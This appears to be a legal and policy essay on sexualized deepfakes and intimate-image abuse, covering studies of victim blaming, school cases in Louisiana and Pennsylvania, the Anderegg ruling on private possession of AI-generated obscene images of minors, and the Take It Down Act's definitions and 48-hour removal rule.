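People do blame victims along the lines the two words suggest. Participants in *Your Photos, Your Fault* (2024) read about a man who distributed nude photographs of his ex-girlfriend after a break-up. They thought her more at fault, and him more justified, if she had cheated on him. Several of the studies Parton and Rogers reviewed found more blame for victims who had taken the image themselves, which is the closest most victims come to performing. Another found the most blame when the offender was an ex-partner and the least when he was a stranger. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

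In all of these experiments, though, participants were reacting to the facts of a story, and they might have reacted the same way whatever label the researchers had used. *Gendered Public Support for Criminalizing "Revenge Porn"* reports that respondents in a non-random online poll of nearly 500 American adults strongly supported making revenge porn a crime, but that support fell when the question specified that the victim had taken the picture. This counts slightly against the label theory, because the phrase alone reduced support less than the added fact did.

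The familiar story may also bring the victim some sympathy. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave descriptions of AI-generated sexual images to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents strongly condemned the images and found those of an intimate partner more unacceptable than those of a celebrity. They were judging the act, not the victim, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that any hint of a relationship turns people against her.

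The label itself could still raise blame if it leads people to assume a provocation or a performance that nobody has mentioned. This is a reasonable guess, and an inexpensive experiment could settle it.

### Reporting and the police

The evidence that blame keeps victims away from the police is better, although much of it comes from interviews. Eaton and McGlynn (2020) review the psychological research and cite interviews with 70 Canadian police officers, who often did not regard sharing intimate images without consent as sexual violence. Their review also found that victims tend not to seek help and that some blame themselves. In the Australian research that Parton and Rogers describe, police, academics and advocates attributed low reporting partly to victim-blaming by the police. Victims in other studies feared that officers would blame them for creating the image. Another study found that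 officers blamed victims of online abuse by a partner more if they had delayed reporting it, so if fear of blame causes the delay, it may expose victims to more blame.

Causation may also run the other way. Parton and Rogers suggest that when offences go unpunished because they are hard to prosecute, people may find it convenient to conclude that the victim was at fault. If so, better statutes might reduce blame without a change in vocabulary. Most of this research also concerns real images, and an officer who blames a woman for sending a photograph may react differently when software generated the image.

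### The victim's conduct as an element

The claim about elements can be checked by reading the statutes. Eaton and McGlynn point out that laws in some American states covered only images taken without consent, which excluded any picture the victim had first shared herself. Under such a law, the defence's best argument is about the victim's own conduct.

Requiring proof that the victim expected privacy has a similar effect. Before Virginia's 2023 elections, somebody distributed videos of Susanna Gibson, a nurse practitioner running for the state's House of Delegates, having sex with her husband. The videos reportedly came from a website where members livestream sex for tips. Gibson lost by fewer than 1,000 votes. In the Ms. Magazine article *We Have to Stop Calling it ‘Revenge Porn’*, the legal scholars Jessica Magaldi and Jonathan Sales argue that the only legal question should be whether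 she consented to the distribution. Yet they also explain at some length how careful Gibson was to choose a site that admitted only consenting adults and forbade copying. Virginia's statute does not require prosecutors to defend her behaviour in this way, but they would have to in a state where the victim's expectation of privacy is an element of the crime.

When the image is fabricated, this element shifts attention to the clothed photograph and to whom the victim showed it, as in New York's provision for civil claims. A consent element also raises questions about the victim, but they concern whether she agreed to the image in dispute. Magaldi and Sales mainly object that the word "revenge" led legislators to require an intent to harm. Even if it did, that requirement concerns the offender's state of mind, so it makes a statute too narrow without inviting blame for the victim.

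### Blame when nobody took a picture

Telling a victim that she should not have taken a nude picture makes no sense when software made it from a clothed photograph. If people blamed victims only for taking or sending nudes, the blame should disappear in these cases.

People still place some blame on victims of sexualized deepfakes. *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one AI-generated nude of a person who did not exist and was asked to imagine that somebody had downloaded a clothed picture from that person's social media page, undressed it with an app and posted the result on the same platform. Participants then rated how much the victim was to blame, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). American participants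 gave average ratings of 2.58 for the creation of the image and 2.71 for its sharing, while the British and Australian averages were between 2.26 and 2.35. Average ratings of the perpetrator's responsibility were above 4 in every country. The gap between Americans and Britons was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and nationality explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in blame.

Participants assigned the victim some blame even though the instructions called the picture a "deepfake nude" and used neither "revenge" nor "porn". They knew nothing about the victim's conduct except that the victim had posted an ordinary photograph, so some of the blame may have shifted to posting it. It may equally be the modest blame that people assign to almost anyone who comes to harm, including scam victims. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because no group judged a real leaked nude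 for comparison.

Eaton and colleagues had also expected men to blame victims more than women did, as men usually do in studies of real images. They found no significant difference in blame, but men rated the harm to victims lower. For the creation of the image, men's average harm rating was 3.98 and women's was 4.23. Critics of the word "fake" would expect this kind of disagreement, over how much had happened to the victim.

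People seem to blame deepfake victims more when the victim performed in the original footage. In *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims*, a preprint, 321 participants read about deepfakes that used either a person's face or a person's body. They placed more blame on the person whose body was used, and expected that person to suffer less. The difference grew when the description identified the victim as a sex worker, although participants thought the act equally criminal in every version. Even if the performer consented to the original film, nobody asked for consent to the deepfake.

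If blame does move to posting, the resulting advice will be very hard to follow, because a girl who wanted to be safe would also have to stay out of the yearbook and off sports teams. In a lawsuit against Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania, families allege that two boys made about 350 sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) lists the alleged sources as school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) reports that middle-school boys in North Carolina used a softball photo.

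### An expulsion in Louisiana

On the morning of 26 August 2025, a 13-year-old girl at Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, went with two friends to the guidance counsellor because they had heard that boys were passing around AI-generated nudes of girls at the school. Hollingsworth and Brook (2025), writing for the Associated Press, report that she went to support her friends and did not know at first that there were images of her too. A sheriff's deputy assigned to the school searched social media and found nothing. The boys were using Snapchat, which deletes messages soon after people view them. The principal doubted that the pictures existed. "Kids lie a lot," she said later, when the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked one boy's phone.

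That afternoon, the girl boarded the school bus and saw a boy showing the images to a friend. She slapped him, then hit him again. After two classmates also hit him, she climbed over a seat and punched and stomped on him.

The school district moved to expel her for 89 school days, and a disciplinary panel did so three weeks later. She spent more than ten weeks away from the school. On 5 November, the school board let her return at once, on probation until late January, but KPEL, a local radio station, reports that the expulsion stayed on her record. The district declined to discuss discipline for the boys, citing privacy law, and her lawyer knew of none.

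Detectives began investigating on the day of the fight, according to Audacy's *Middle schooler generated A.I. nudes of classmates, Lafourche authorities say*. They found images of eight students and two adults. On the day of the girl's disciplinary hearing, the sheriff's office charged one boy with ten counts under a new state law against disseminating AI-created images, and in December it brought the same charges against a second boy. It declined to charge the girl, citing the "totality of the circumstances". News reports mention no separate decision by a prosecutor. By March 2026, the case had prompted two further bills, according to Curtis (2026) in *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images*.

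The case is weaker evidence for the critique of the label than it first appears. No official is on record as telling the girl that she should not have posted a photograph. The principal disbelieved her, and the district then treated the matter as a fight, which it also was. The superintendent was right on the facts when he told the board that people can be "both victims and perpetrators". But a school fight is also a ready-made category, in which the offender is the pupil who hits, and that morning's complaints could count only as an excuse. The sheriff's office had a reason to look for the people who spread the images, because there was an offence written to cover them. It also had three weeks and powers to investigate, and on the first day its own deputy had done no better than the principal.

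### Keeping the familiar name

Some people, sometimes including critics of the familiar terms, keep using them because the public understands them. Gibson called what had happened to her "revenge porn". Umbach and colleagues regard "revenge pornography" as a perpetrator's term but used "deepfake pornography" in reporting their survey because more people recognise it. McGlynn and Toparlak prefer "sexual digital forgeries" but mostly write "sexually explicit deepfakes" because it is easier to understand. A victim searching for help will probably type the words she has heard, and she is unlikely to have come across the sixteen competing terms in the research literature.

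Familiarity is a good reason for a helpline to use the term "revenge porn" on its website. It is a weaker reason for putting the term in a statute or a police manual, because the public associates it with one particular story. Public Health Post describes a study in which college students read about a partner who shared private images after a break-up. When the researchers made the offender a woman and the victim a man, the students were less likely to call it revenge porn or to recommend going to the police. The argument from familiarity is weaker still for fabricated images, since Henry and colleagues found that respondents knew little about the technology.

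The label "pornography" is hardest to defend when the victim is a child. Yiota Souras, a lawyer at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, told The 19th (2024) that calling every sexually explicit image pornographic affects how police, juries and doctors see the crime, and implies that the children took part willingly.

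## Child pornography and obscenity law when no child was photographed

If the woman in example A had been a girl of sixteen, the stranger would face much harsher law. Federal prosecutors would not have to prove that he meant to harm her or that she expected privacy, as many revenge porn statutes require, and a minor's consent does not count. The law is strict because, until recently, somebody usually had to abuse a child to make such a picture. Software can now make one without that abuse, and American judges and legislators have argued since the 1990s about how much of child pornography law still applies when it does.

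Federal statutes still use the term "child pornography", but many judges now prefer "child sexual abuse material", or CSAM, for largely the same reasons Souras gave. The newer term describes a photograph of a real child more accurately, but it fits a wholly fabricated image less well because it refers to abuse that did not happen.

### Why obscenity is not the test

The First Amendment protects most sexual material, but not obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors apply the standards of their own community to the first two parts.

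The government may punish people for selling obscene material but not for keeping it at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that police had found in his house. Georgia argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of obscenity, but the justices replied that a state has no business telling a man in his own house what he may read or watch.

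*New York v. Ferber* (1982) took child pornography out of this scheme. New York had banned the promotion of sexual performances by children under sixteen, whether or not they were obscene, and convicted a man who sold two films to an undercover officer. The state's highest court reversed the conviction because the ban could also cover medical and educational works. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, reasoning that the films were a permanent record of a child's abuse, that circulating them made the child's injury worse, and that selling them gave producers a reason to abuse more children. The justices also thought such material had almost no value, but most of their reasoning concerned how the films were made, which did not depend on a jury's opinion of their content.

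Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, the Court extended the rule to possession at home. The defendant relied on *Stanley* after police found four photographs in his house. The justices answered that Ohio was trying to destroy a market that depended on the exploitation of children, not to control his thoughts.

### Congress tries twice

In 1996 Congress extended child pornography law to any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, challenged the wording, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The 1996 act did not require obscenity, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*. The justices held that *Ferber* did not apply because no child had been abused to make a virtual image. Like the House of Lords in the Prestel case,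 they refused to extend a legal category beyond the facts that had justified it.

Congress responded to the 2002 ruling with the PROTECT Act of 2003. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), a brief by two defence lawyers, quotes the Senate report on the bill, which described it as carefully written to stay within that ruling. One part of the Act lets prosecutors treat an image as child pornography if it is virtually indistinguishable from a picture of a real minor, but gives the defendant a complete defence if he proves that nobody used a real minor to make it.

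The other part, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, borrows from obscenity law. It punishes people who produce, distribute, receive or possess an obscene depiction of a minor, including a drawing or cartoon, and prosecutors need not prove that the minor exists. The penalties, including those for simple possession, are the same as for child pornography.

This combination has held up when the charge involves distribution. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering several midwestern states, upheld a conviction over cartoon images. The court rejected Seaton's argument that he was protected because the images showed no real child, since the First Amendment does not protect obscenity whether the child is real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court in March 2026 to review the case.

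But section 1466A also makes jurors decide whether their community would find the image patently offensive, which has little to do with children's safety. Relying on the obscenity category also brought in the exception for private possession from *Stanley*.

### The Anderegg prosecution

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user who appeared to have sent AI-generated images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Federal prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and with transferring them to a child under sixteen. They conceded that the images did not depict any actual child.

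In February 2025 the district judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge as unconstitutional and kept the other three. The government appealed the dismissal. On 25 August 2026 a unanimous panel of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin, upheld it in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, an opinion written by Lee (2026).

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because of the link to interstate commerce that Section 1466A requires. Prosecutors planned to prove that link by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software. The judges thought this reasoning would have defeated the right in *Stanley* itself, since the reels of film in that case had almost certainly crossed state lines too. In *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*, Pfefferkorn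 (2025) notes that she had made the same objection a year before the district court's ruling, arguing that a broad enough link to commerce would eliminate the right. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults. The panel replied that the decision had depended on where Stanley kept the films, not on what they showed.

The Supreme Court said in *Stanley* that compelling reasons might override the right to possess obscene material at home. The government offered four such reasons, and the panel found that the Court had already rejected each of them in 2002.

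The first was that offenders could use fabricated images to groom children. Lee accepted that offenders use obscene images this way and that realistic fakes might be more dangerous than the cartoons of 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults just because it might reach children.

The second was that the images could make abuse seem normal to the people who view them. The justices had asked in 2002 for a much stronger and more direct connection between virtual images and abuse, and new evidence might have supplied it. Lee compared the government's brief with the one it had filed in the earlier case and found the same arguments. The panel also looked at some of the research and called it inconclusive. In a 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission, 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence.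 That figure does not establish that viewing the images caused the conduct, and an earlier commission report found that most research suggested viewing alone does not.

The third argument was that a ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse. The Court found this implausible in 2002, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child if a fake would sell as well. That reasoning depends on fakes being easy to make. According to the 2003 Senate report, realistic fakes were expected to remain prohibitively expensive for the foreseeable future. They are now cheap, so if the justices were right, the market for real images should be shrinking, though their opinion cites no evidence either way.

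The change in technology has strengthened the last argument the most. Prosecutors who cannot tell a fabricated child from a real one may fail to convict people who hold pictures of real abuse, and police may waste time searching for children who do not exist. The National Association of Attorneys General article *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* reports that the national clearinghouse for child exploitation tips received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025. Some of that increase comes from companies reporting more, and some of the reports concern text requests, not pictures, but the burden on investigators is real. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2002, holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech, and the panel had to follow that ruling. The argument also fit this prosecution poorly, because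 the government had conceded that there was no real child to find.

### The concurrence and any further review

Lee also wrote a concurrence, which one of his two colleagues, Judge Kolar, joined. In it, he asked the Supreme Court for guidance (LAW.co, *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). He recalled that in 2002 Justice Thomas had foreseen a day when technology would make it impossible to prove that an image showed a real child, and had thought the government might then have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images. Lee wrote that, according to some experts, that day may have come.

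He added a point that the government had not raised. Researchers had found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If people want such images as training material, demand for fabricated pictures could increase demand for real ones, the opposite of what the Court assumed in 2002. This argument would bring the case closer to *Osborne*, but it depends on evidence about particular models and their training data. Lee said the record was too thin to settle it.

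He asked for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise", which suggests he was not sure that this was the one. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the case would reach the Supreme Court. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argued that the reasoning of the 2002 decision at least deserves reconsideration, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also called for the justices to clarify the law. The ordinary deadline for petitioning the Supreme Court was 23 November 2026, although a justice can extend it and a request for rehearing would delay it. No petition seems to have attracted public notice.

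The justices may also see no urgent disagreement to resolve. The Eighth Circuit's cartoon case concerned a charge of possession with intent to distribute, not simple possession. The same court upheld the possession provision in 2019, but it was rejecting a claim that the provision was invalid in every application. Anderegg won on the narrower argument that the provision was invalid as applied to his own possession at home.

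### What prosecutors can still charge

Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. Judge Peterson refused to extend *Stanley* to production, so under his ruling a person may have a right to keep an image even if making it was a crime. The government had no reason to appeal the production ruling, and the Seventh Circuit did not review it. Anderegg can challenge it if a jury convicts him.

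Pfefferkorn thinks the remaining charges are enough for prosecutors. She is probably right about people who share such images or send them to children, and receiving them is also a crime. The ruling mainly helps people when the government can prove only that they possessed an image at home.

The protection also applies only inside the home. NAAG describes *United States v. Yener*, a Florida case from January 2026 in which the defendant relied on Judge Peterson's reasoning. The court accepted most of it but kept the possession charge, because investigators had found the images on a phone he had with him at a diner and in a storage unit. A rule about film reels kept in a house makes less sense for a phone that its owner carries everywhere.

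None of this proves that the borrowed category distorted the result. *Stanley* limits how far the state may reach into private life, and a court can protect private thought without misjudging the harm. The doubtful step was making the protection of children depend on law about public decency, which recognises a private sphere where the public cannot take offence. A possession law based on danger to children would at least have required the government to produce evidence of that danger.

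Congress has instead considered applying more of the child pornography rules to the obscenity offence. The ENFORCE Act, which the Senate passed in December 2025, would extend sex offender registration, a presumption of detention before trial and other consequences to section 1466A. As of August 2026, the House had not voted on it. Another bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act, would remove the defence that no real minor was used to make the image. Child pornography law would then again cover images that depict no real child, which is what the Supreme Court objected to in 2002.

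State laws raise the same problem. KQ2, a Missouri television station, reports that 46 states had criminalised AI-generated child sexual abuse material by August 2026, while NAAG counts at least thirty that expressly mention generative AI. California's definition covers what "appears to be" a person under 18, which is close to the federal wording struck down in 2002. A state that uses such wording without also requiring obscenity is open to the same challenge. *Illinois man charged under Wisconsin AI child porn law* (Ramirez, 2026) describes a defence lawyer raising constitutional objections to three possession charges. The complaint alleges that the defendant used an AI generator and photos. If those photos showed real children, the *Anderegg* ruling would not help him much.

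### A real child in a fabricated picture

The 1996 act had a separate provision for innocent pictures of real children that somebody had altered by computer to make the pictures sexual. In 2002 the Supreme Court did not rule on this provision because nobody in the case had challenged it, but the justices remarked that such pictures affect the interests of real children and are therefore closer to those in *Ferber*.

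Congress kept a federal provision that treats an image as child pornography if someone has altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the image is not obscene. As in Virginia's revenge porn statute, a person is identifiable if viewers can recognize them by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature.

Most of the federal prosecutions over AI-generated material that Pfefferkorn had seen by 2025 involved altered images of real children. Wisconsin Public Radio's *People using AI to create child porn is a growing problem* mentions two men convicted in such federal cases, a child psychiatrist in North Carolina and a registered sex offender in Pittsburgh. The constitutional difficulty in *Anderegg* is therefore narrow, at least for now.

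The argument from *Ferber* applies only partly in these cases. The child was not abused to make the picture, but she is real and recognisable, and she is injured again each time somebody passes it on. Appeals courts have relied on this injury in different ways. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit accepted that the image involved no abuse of the child. It therefore applied the most demanding constitutional test and found that the law satisfied it. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect such images at all.

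| Image | Must it be obscene to be a crime? | Can the government punish possession at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | No | Yes, since *Osborne* |
| Sexual image altered to show an identifiable child | No | Yes, under federal law, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it |
| Obscene image of no real child | Yes | No, according to the Seventh Circuit |
| Image of no real child that is not obscene | It is not a crime | No, since *Free Speech Coalition* |

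The middle rows will be hard to tell apart in some cases. NAAG notes that image generators learn from pictures of real people, so it is unclear whether a generated child could turn out to be identifiable.

The category of child pornography can also be too narrow to protect a real child. Federal law requires "sexually explicit conduct", and nudity alone does not always qualify. A fake nude of a sixteen-year-old could therefore harm her badly without legally being child pornography. The newer federal crime of publishing digital forgeries covers some of these pictures.

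### When the offender is a classmate

In school cases, the offender may be the victim's fourteen-year-old classmate rather than the adult people usually picture, who has power over a child and a sexual interest in children. The elements of the offence still fit, because a statute that punishes "any person" has no exception for children. The girl also avoids some of the questions that a revenge porn law would raise, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the boy wanted to hurt her, and it doesn't matter that he found the photograph on her public account.

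For the same reason, the statute can produce strange results on different facts. In *State v. Gray* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State upheld the conviction of a 17-year-old who had sent a sexual photograph of himself to an adult woman. The law punished anyone who distributed such a picture of a minor, and the majority found no exception for minors who distributed pictures of themselves. He had to register as a sex offender. Like the computer memory in the Prestel prosecution, the teenager had to fill two roles, as both the offender and the child whom the law protected. Washington's legislature created lighter offences for teenagers two years later.

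A boy who fabricates a picture of a classmate is a different case because he has injured somebody else, and there is little wrong with treating that as a serious offence. In December 2024, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged the two boys in the Lancaster Country Day School case with offences that included possessing child pornography and "sexual abuse of children", the state's name for its child pornography offence. The prosecutors took the girls' complaints seriously, but that name describes something the boys were not accused of doing, and an employer who sees it on a record years later will probably imagine a different crime.

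Sex-offender registration is the clearest example of distortion. It is meant to warn a community about people who may abuse children, and there is little reason to presume this of a boy who used an app to make a sexual image from a photograph of a girl his own age. Ordering him to delete the pictures or stay away from her responds to the harm he did to her. What happens to him depends largely on the state and on whether the case stays in juvenile court, where judges have more freedom to order counselling and records are usually confidential. Heavy penalties can also hurt victims if officials think they are too harsh for a fourteen-year-old and decide not to charge him.

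The law on possession creates a further problem because it treats the image as contraband no matter who holds it. In Louisiana, the girls at Sixth Ward Middle School had no pictures to show the principal, since Snapchat had deleted them. A friend who had saved a few as proof might have been committing a crime herself if they were explicit enough. Federal law gives a defence to someone who has fewer than three such images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but few thirteen-year-olds are likely to know that. The ban on possession makes sense for collectors, but among schoolchildren it discourages the people most likely to come forward from keeping evidence.

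Some families have sued the companies that sell the tools. In October 2025 a 16-year-old filed a federal lawsuit in New Jersey against the developer of Clothoff, alleging that classmates had used the service on photographs she posted when she was 14. According to NAAG's summary, her complaint accuses the operators of running their sites without safeguards against making child pornography and of charging extra for more explicit results. If the allegations are true, the old category of child pornography fits the operators better than it fits her classmates, because the operators had the commercial motive described in *Ferber*, even though they never met a child.

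## Definitions and procedures copied into deepfake statutes

American legislators have also written statutes specifically for fabricated images, so that prosecutors need not fit them into an offence meant for something else. These statutes still have to define which body parts make an image intimate, and drafters can easily copy the definition from an existing law. Congress did so in the Take It Down Act of 2025, as did Minnesota in House File 1606 (HF 1606), a ban on nudification tools that took effect on 1 August 2026. The federal list of body parts is too short to cover many of the images people now make. Minnesota's list is broad enough to include a man's chest.

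### Where the federal definition came from

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the act makes it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images online, whether real or fabricated, and requires platforms to remove such images when the person shown complains. Both parts rely on the term "intimate visual depiction", which Congress defined by pointing to a 2022 law that lets victims of revenge porn sue in federal court.

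That law, as printed in U.S. Congress' *2022 US Code* (2022), covers pictures of an identifiable person's "uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus, or post-pubescent female nipple", of sexual fluids on or from the person's body, and of sexually explicit conduct. The 2022 drafters took the meaning of "visual depiction" from federal child pornography law, which is older still.

Congress wrote the 2022 law with leaked pictures in mind, defining the victim as someone "whose body appears" in the image. That definition fits face swaps badly, because they put the victim's face on another person's body. Congress seems to have noticed the problem by 2025, when the Take It Down Act protected anyone who "appears in whole or in part" and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature is shown. But it did not amend the 2022 law, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether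 the victim of a fabricated image can sue under that law.

Congress did not revise the list of body parts when it copied the definition into deepfake law. Requiring those parts to be "uncovered" is reasonable for a leaked photograph, because nobody chose the woman's clothing to avoid the statute. Someone using an image generator decides how much the clothing covers, so he can set out to humiliate a woman and make an image that falls just outside the definition.

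### The Grok images

In the winter of 2025–26, users of X made sexualized images on a very large scale with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. A new feature let them edit a photograph with Grok and post the result with one click, and many asked for women in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) includes figures that RAINN, an American organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, gave to Minnesota legislators. Researchers estimated that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in the feature's first 11 days, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them showed children.

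The estimate is a poor guide to how many of the images could have led to a federal charge, because "sexualized" is a much wider term than "intimate visual depiction". The federal definition, like New York's, excludes a picture of a woman in a bikini unless it also shows sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Oddly, it covers a picture of a fully dressed woman with sexual fluid on her face.

A nipple visible through wet or sheer fabric is covered in one ordinary sense of the word and uncovered in another. A prosecutor could argue that Congress cared about what viewers can see. The defence could invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Congress could have used clearer wording. Minnesota Legislature's *617.292 Definitions*, an older state provision, defines nudity to include body parts shown with "less than a fully opaque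 covering", which includes see-through fabric.

Whether the gap for bikini pictures is a distortion depends again on what the harm is. A bikini picture is a lesser wrong if the harm is exposure, but the amount of fabric should matter much less if the harm is losing control over one's sexual image. Pictures of people in swimwear are also common, and a crime that covered fake ones would catch a lot of harmless jokes. The gap for transparent clothing is harder to defend, because the viewer sees the same parts of the body that make a nude picture illegal.

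In January 2026, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general sent xAI a letter demanding that it do more to stop Grok from producing nonconsensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material (Michigan Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI*, 2026).

### Separate elements for real and fabricated images

The Take It Down Act creates seven offences. Four concern publication, with separate offences for real and fabricated images and for adult and child victims. The other three concern threats to publish. The act calls a fabricated image a "digital forgery". The table compares the offences for adult victims, as the Congressional Research Service describes them.

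| What the prosecution must prove | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The defendant knowingly published it online | The same |
| Privacy or consent | He knew, or should have known, that the victim reasonably expected privacy when somebody made or obtained it | He published it without her consent |
| Earlier exposure | She had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting | The same |
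| Public concern | What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern | The same |
| Harm | He intended harm, or the publication caused it | The same |
| Maximum prison term | Two years | Two years |
| Maximum for threatening to publish | Two years | 18 months |

Congress avoided two of the mistakes in New York's law. Prosecutors in a forgery case don't have to show that anybody expected privacy, so it doesn't matter that the woman in example A had posted her holiday photograph publicly. They also don't have to prove a motive if they can prove harm. If the woman suffered psychologically or lost her job, a stranger can't defend himself by saying he was only trying out the software.

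The element about earlier exposure fits fabricated images less well. It makes sense for a real picture, because a person who has already shown her body in a commercial film has lost some of the privacy the law protects. A fabricated picture shows a body that did not exist before. The woman in example A has never exposed that body to anybody, so the element causes no problem in her case. But if somebody fabricates a new scene with the face of an actress in adult films, the defence could argue that she had already exposed "what is depicted" in a commercial setting, even though nobody filmed that scene.

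The rules for children leave out consent, earlier exposure and public concern, but they are stricter on the prosecution in one respect, because harm to the child is not enough. The defendant must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify somebody sexually. A boy who shares a fabricated nude of a classmate will often have had one of these aims, and a jury can infer it. If he persuades the jury that he was just showing off, the law may protect a 13-year-old girl less than it would protect her teacher, since harm can be enough when the victim is an adult.

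The lower maximum for threats involving forgeries is also questionable. Legislators presumably thought a victim has less to fear from a fake. But a child who receives a convincing fake nude of herself may doubt that anybody will believe her denials, and then the threat works about as well as one involving a real photograph. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child sexual abuse material online, found a guide for offenders that recommended using nudification tools to blackmail children.

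### Whether a fake has to deceive

The word "forgery" implies deception, as it did in the Prestel case, and the Take It Down Act keeps part of that meaning. The Act's official text, U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 12*, requires a digital forgery to be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person when a reasonable person views it as a whole. The defendant doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone, but the depiction must be realistic enough to deceive a reasonable viewer.

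In example A, the stranger labelled the picture as fake. If he wrote the label in the caption, prosecutors can argue that it doesn't count, because the statute compares one picture with another and a caption is not part of the picture. If he printed it in large letters across her stomach, he has a better argument, since a reasonable person looking at the whole image would know it was not authentic. In both cases, the woman's colleagues see the same invented body with her face on it.

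Visible flaws raise the same difficulty as labels. A picture with six fingers on one hand can be distinguished from a real photograph, and perhaps a picture with an absurd setting can be too, but neither flaw would make the woman's position at work much easier.

Without some kind of realism test, the act would cover cartoons and crude caricatures of politicians, and judges would probably strike it down as a restriction on protected speech. Realism also affects the injury, because a convincing picture is usually more humiliating than a stick figure. But "indistinguishable" is a stricter standard than either reason requires. England's looser test, based on what a picture "appears to show", also covers flawed or labelled fakes.

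The Senate seems to have recognized the problem. In January 2026 it passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims of fabricated images sue. The text published by Congress keeps the word "forgery" and the test of being indistinguishable, but adds that a picture qualifies regardless of any label, accompanying information or context. That would defeat the stranger's argument about the caption, and probably the one about the printed letters. The drafters kept the vocabulary of deception but removed one of its main consequences, which is a clumsy way to write a law that isn't aimed at deception.

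The first conviction under the Take It Down Act did not test the copied definitions or procedures. James Strahler, from Ohio, pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, as well as to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His 15-year sentence is far above the new act's maximum of two or three years for publishing a single image, so the older offences probably account for most of it. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether his pictures were indistinguishable from real ones.

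### Removal within 48 hours

The other half of the Take It Down Act came into force on 19 May 2026, several months after the peak of the Grok images. A victim, or somebody she authorises, must send the platform a signed notice that identifies the image, gives enough information to locate it, and briefly states that she believes in good faith that its publication is not consensual. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

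The Take It Down Act uses a notice and takedown procedure, which obliges a platform to remove material after a complaint. It is modelled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which a copyright owner sends a similar signed notice to a website. Congress made the new version stronger. A website that ignores a copyright notice loses its protection from being sued, a risk it may decide to take, whereas a platform that ignores a notice under the Take It Down Act breaks the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty as though the platform had broken a rule against unfair or deceptive business practices. It can do so even against nonprofit organisations, which are normally outside its jurisdiction.

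Congress also left the copyright procedure's protections for people who post material out of the Take It Down Act. Under the 1998 copyright law, the poster can send a counter-notice, and the website may then restore the material unless the copyright owner goes to court. Someone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can be liable for damages. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform is immune from claims if it removes a lawful picture in good faith but risks FTC enforcement if it leaves an unlawful one up, so the cautious course is to remove whatever anyone complains about.

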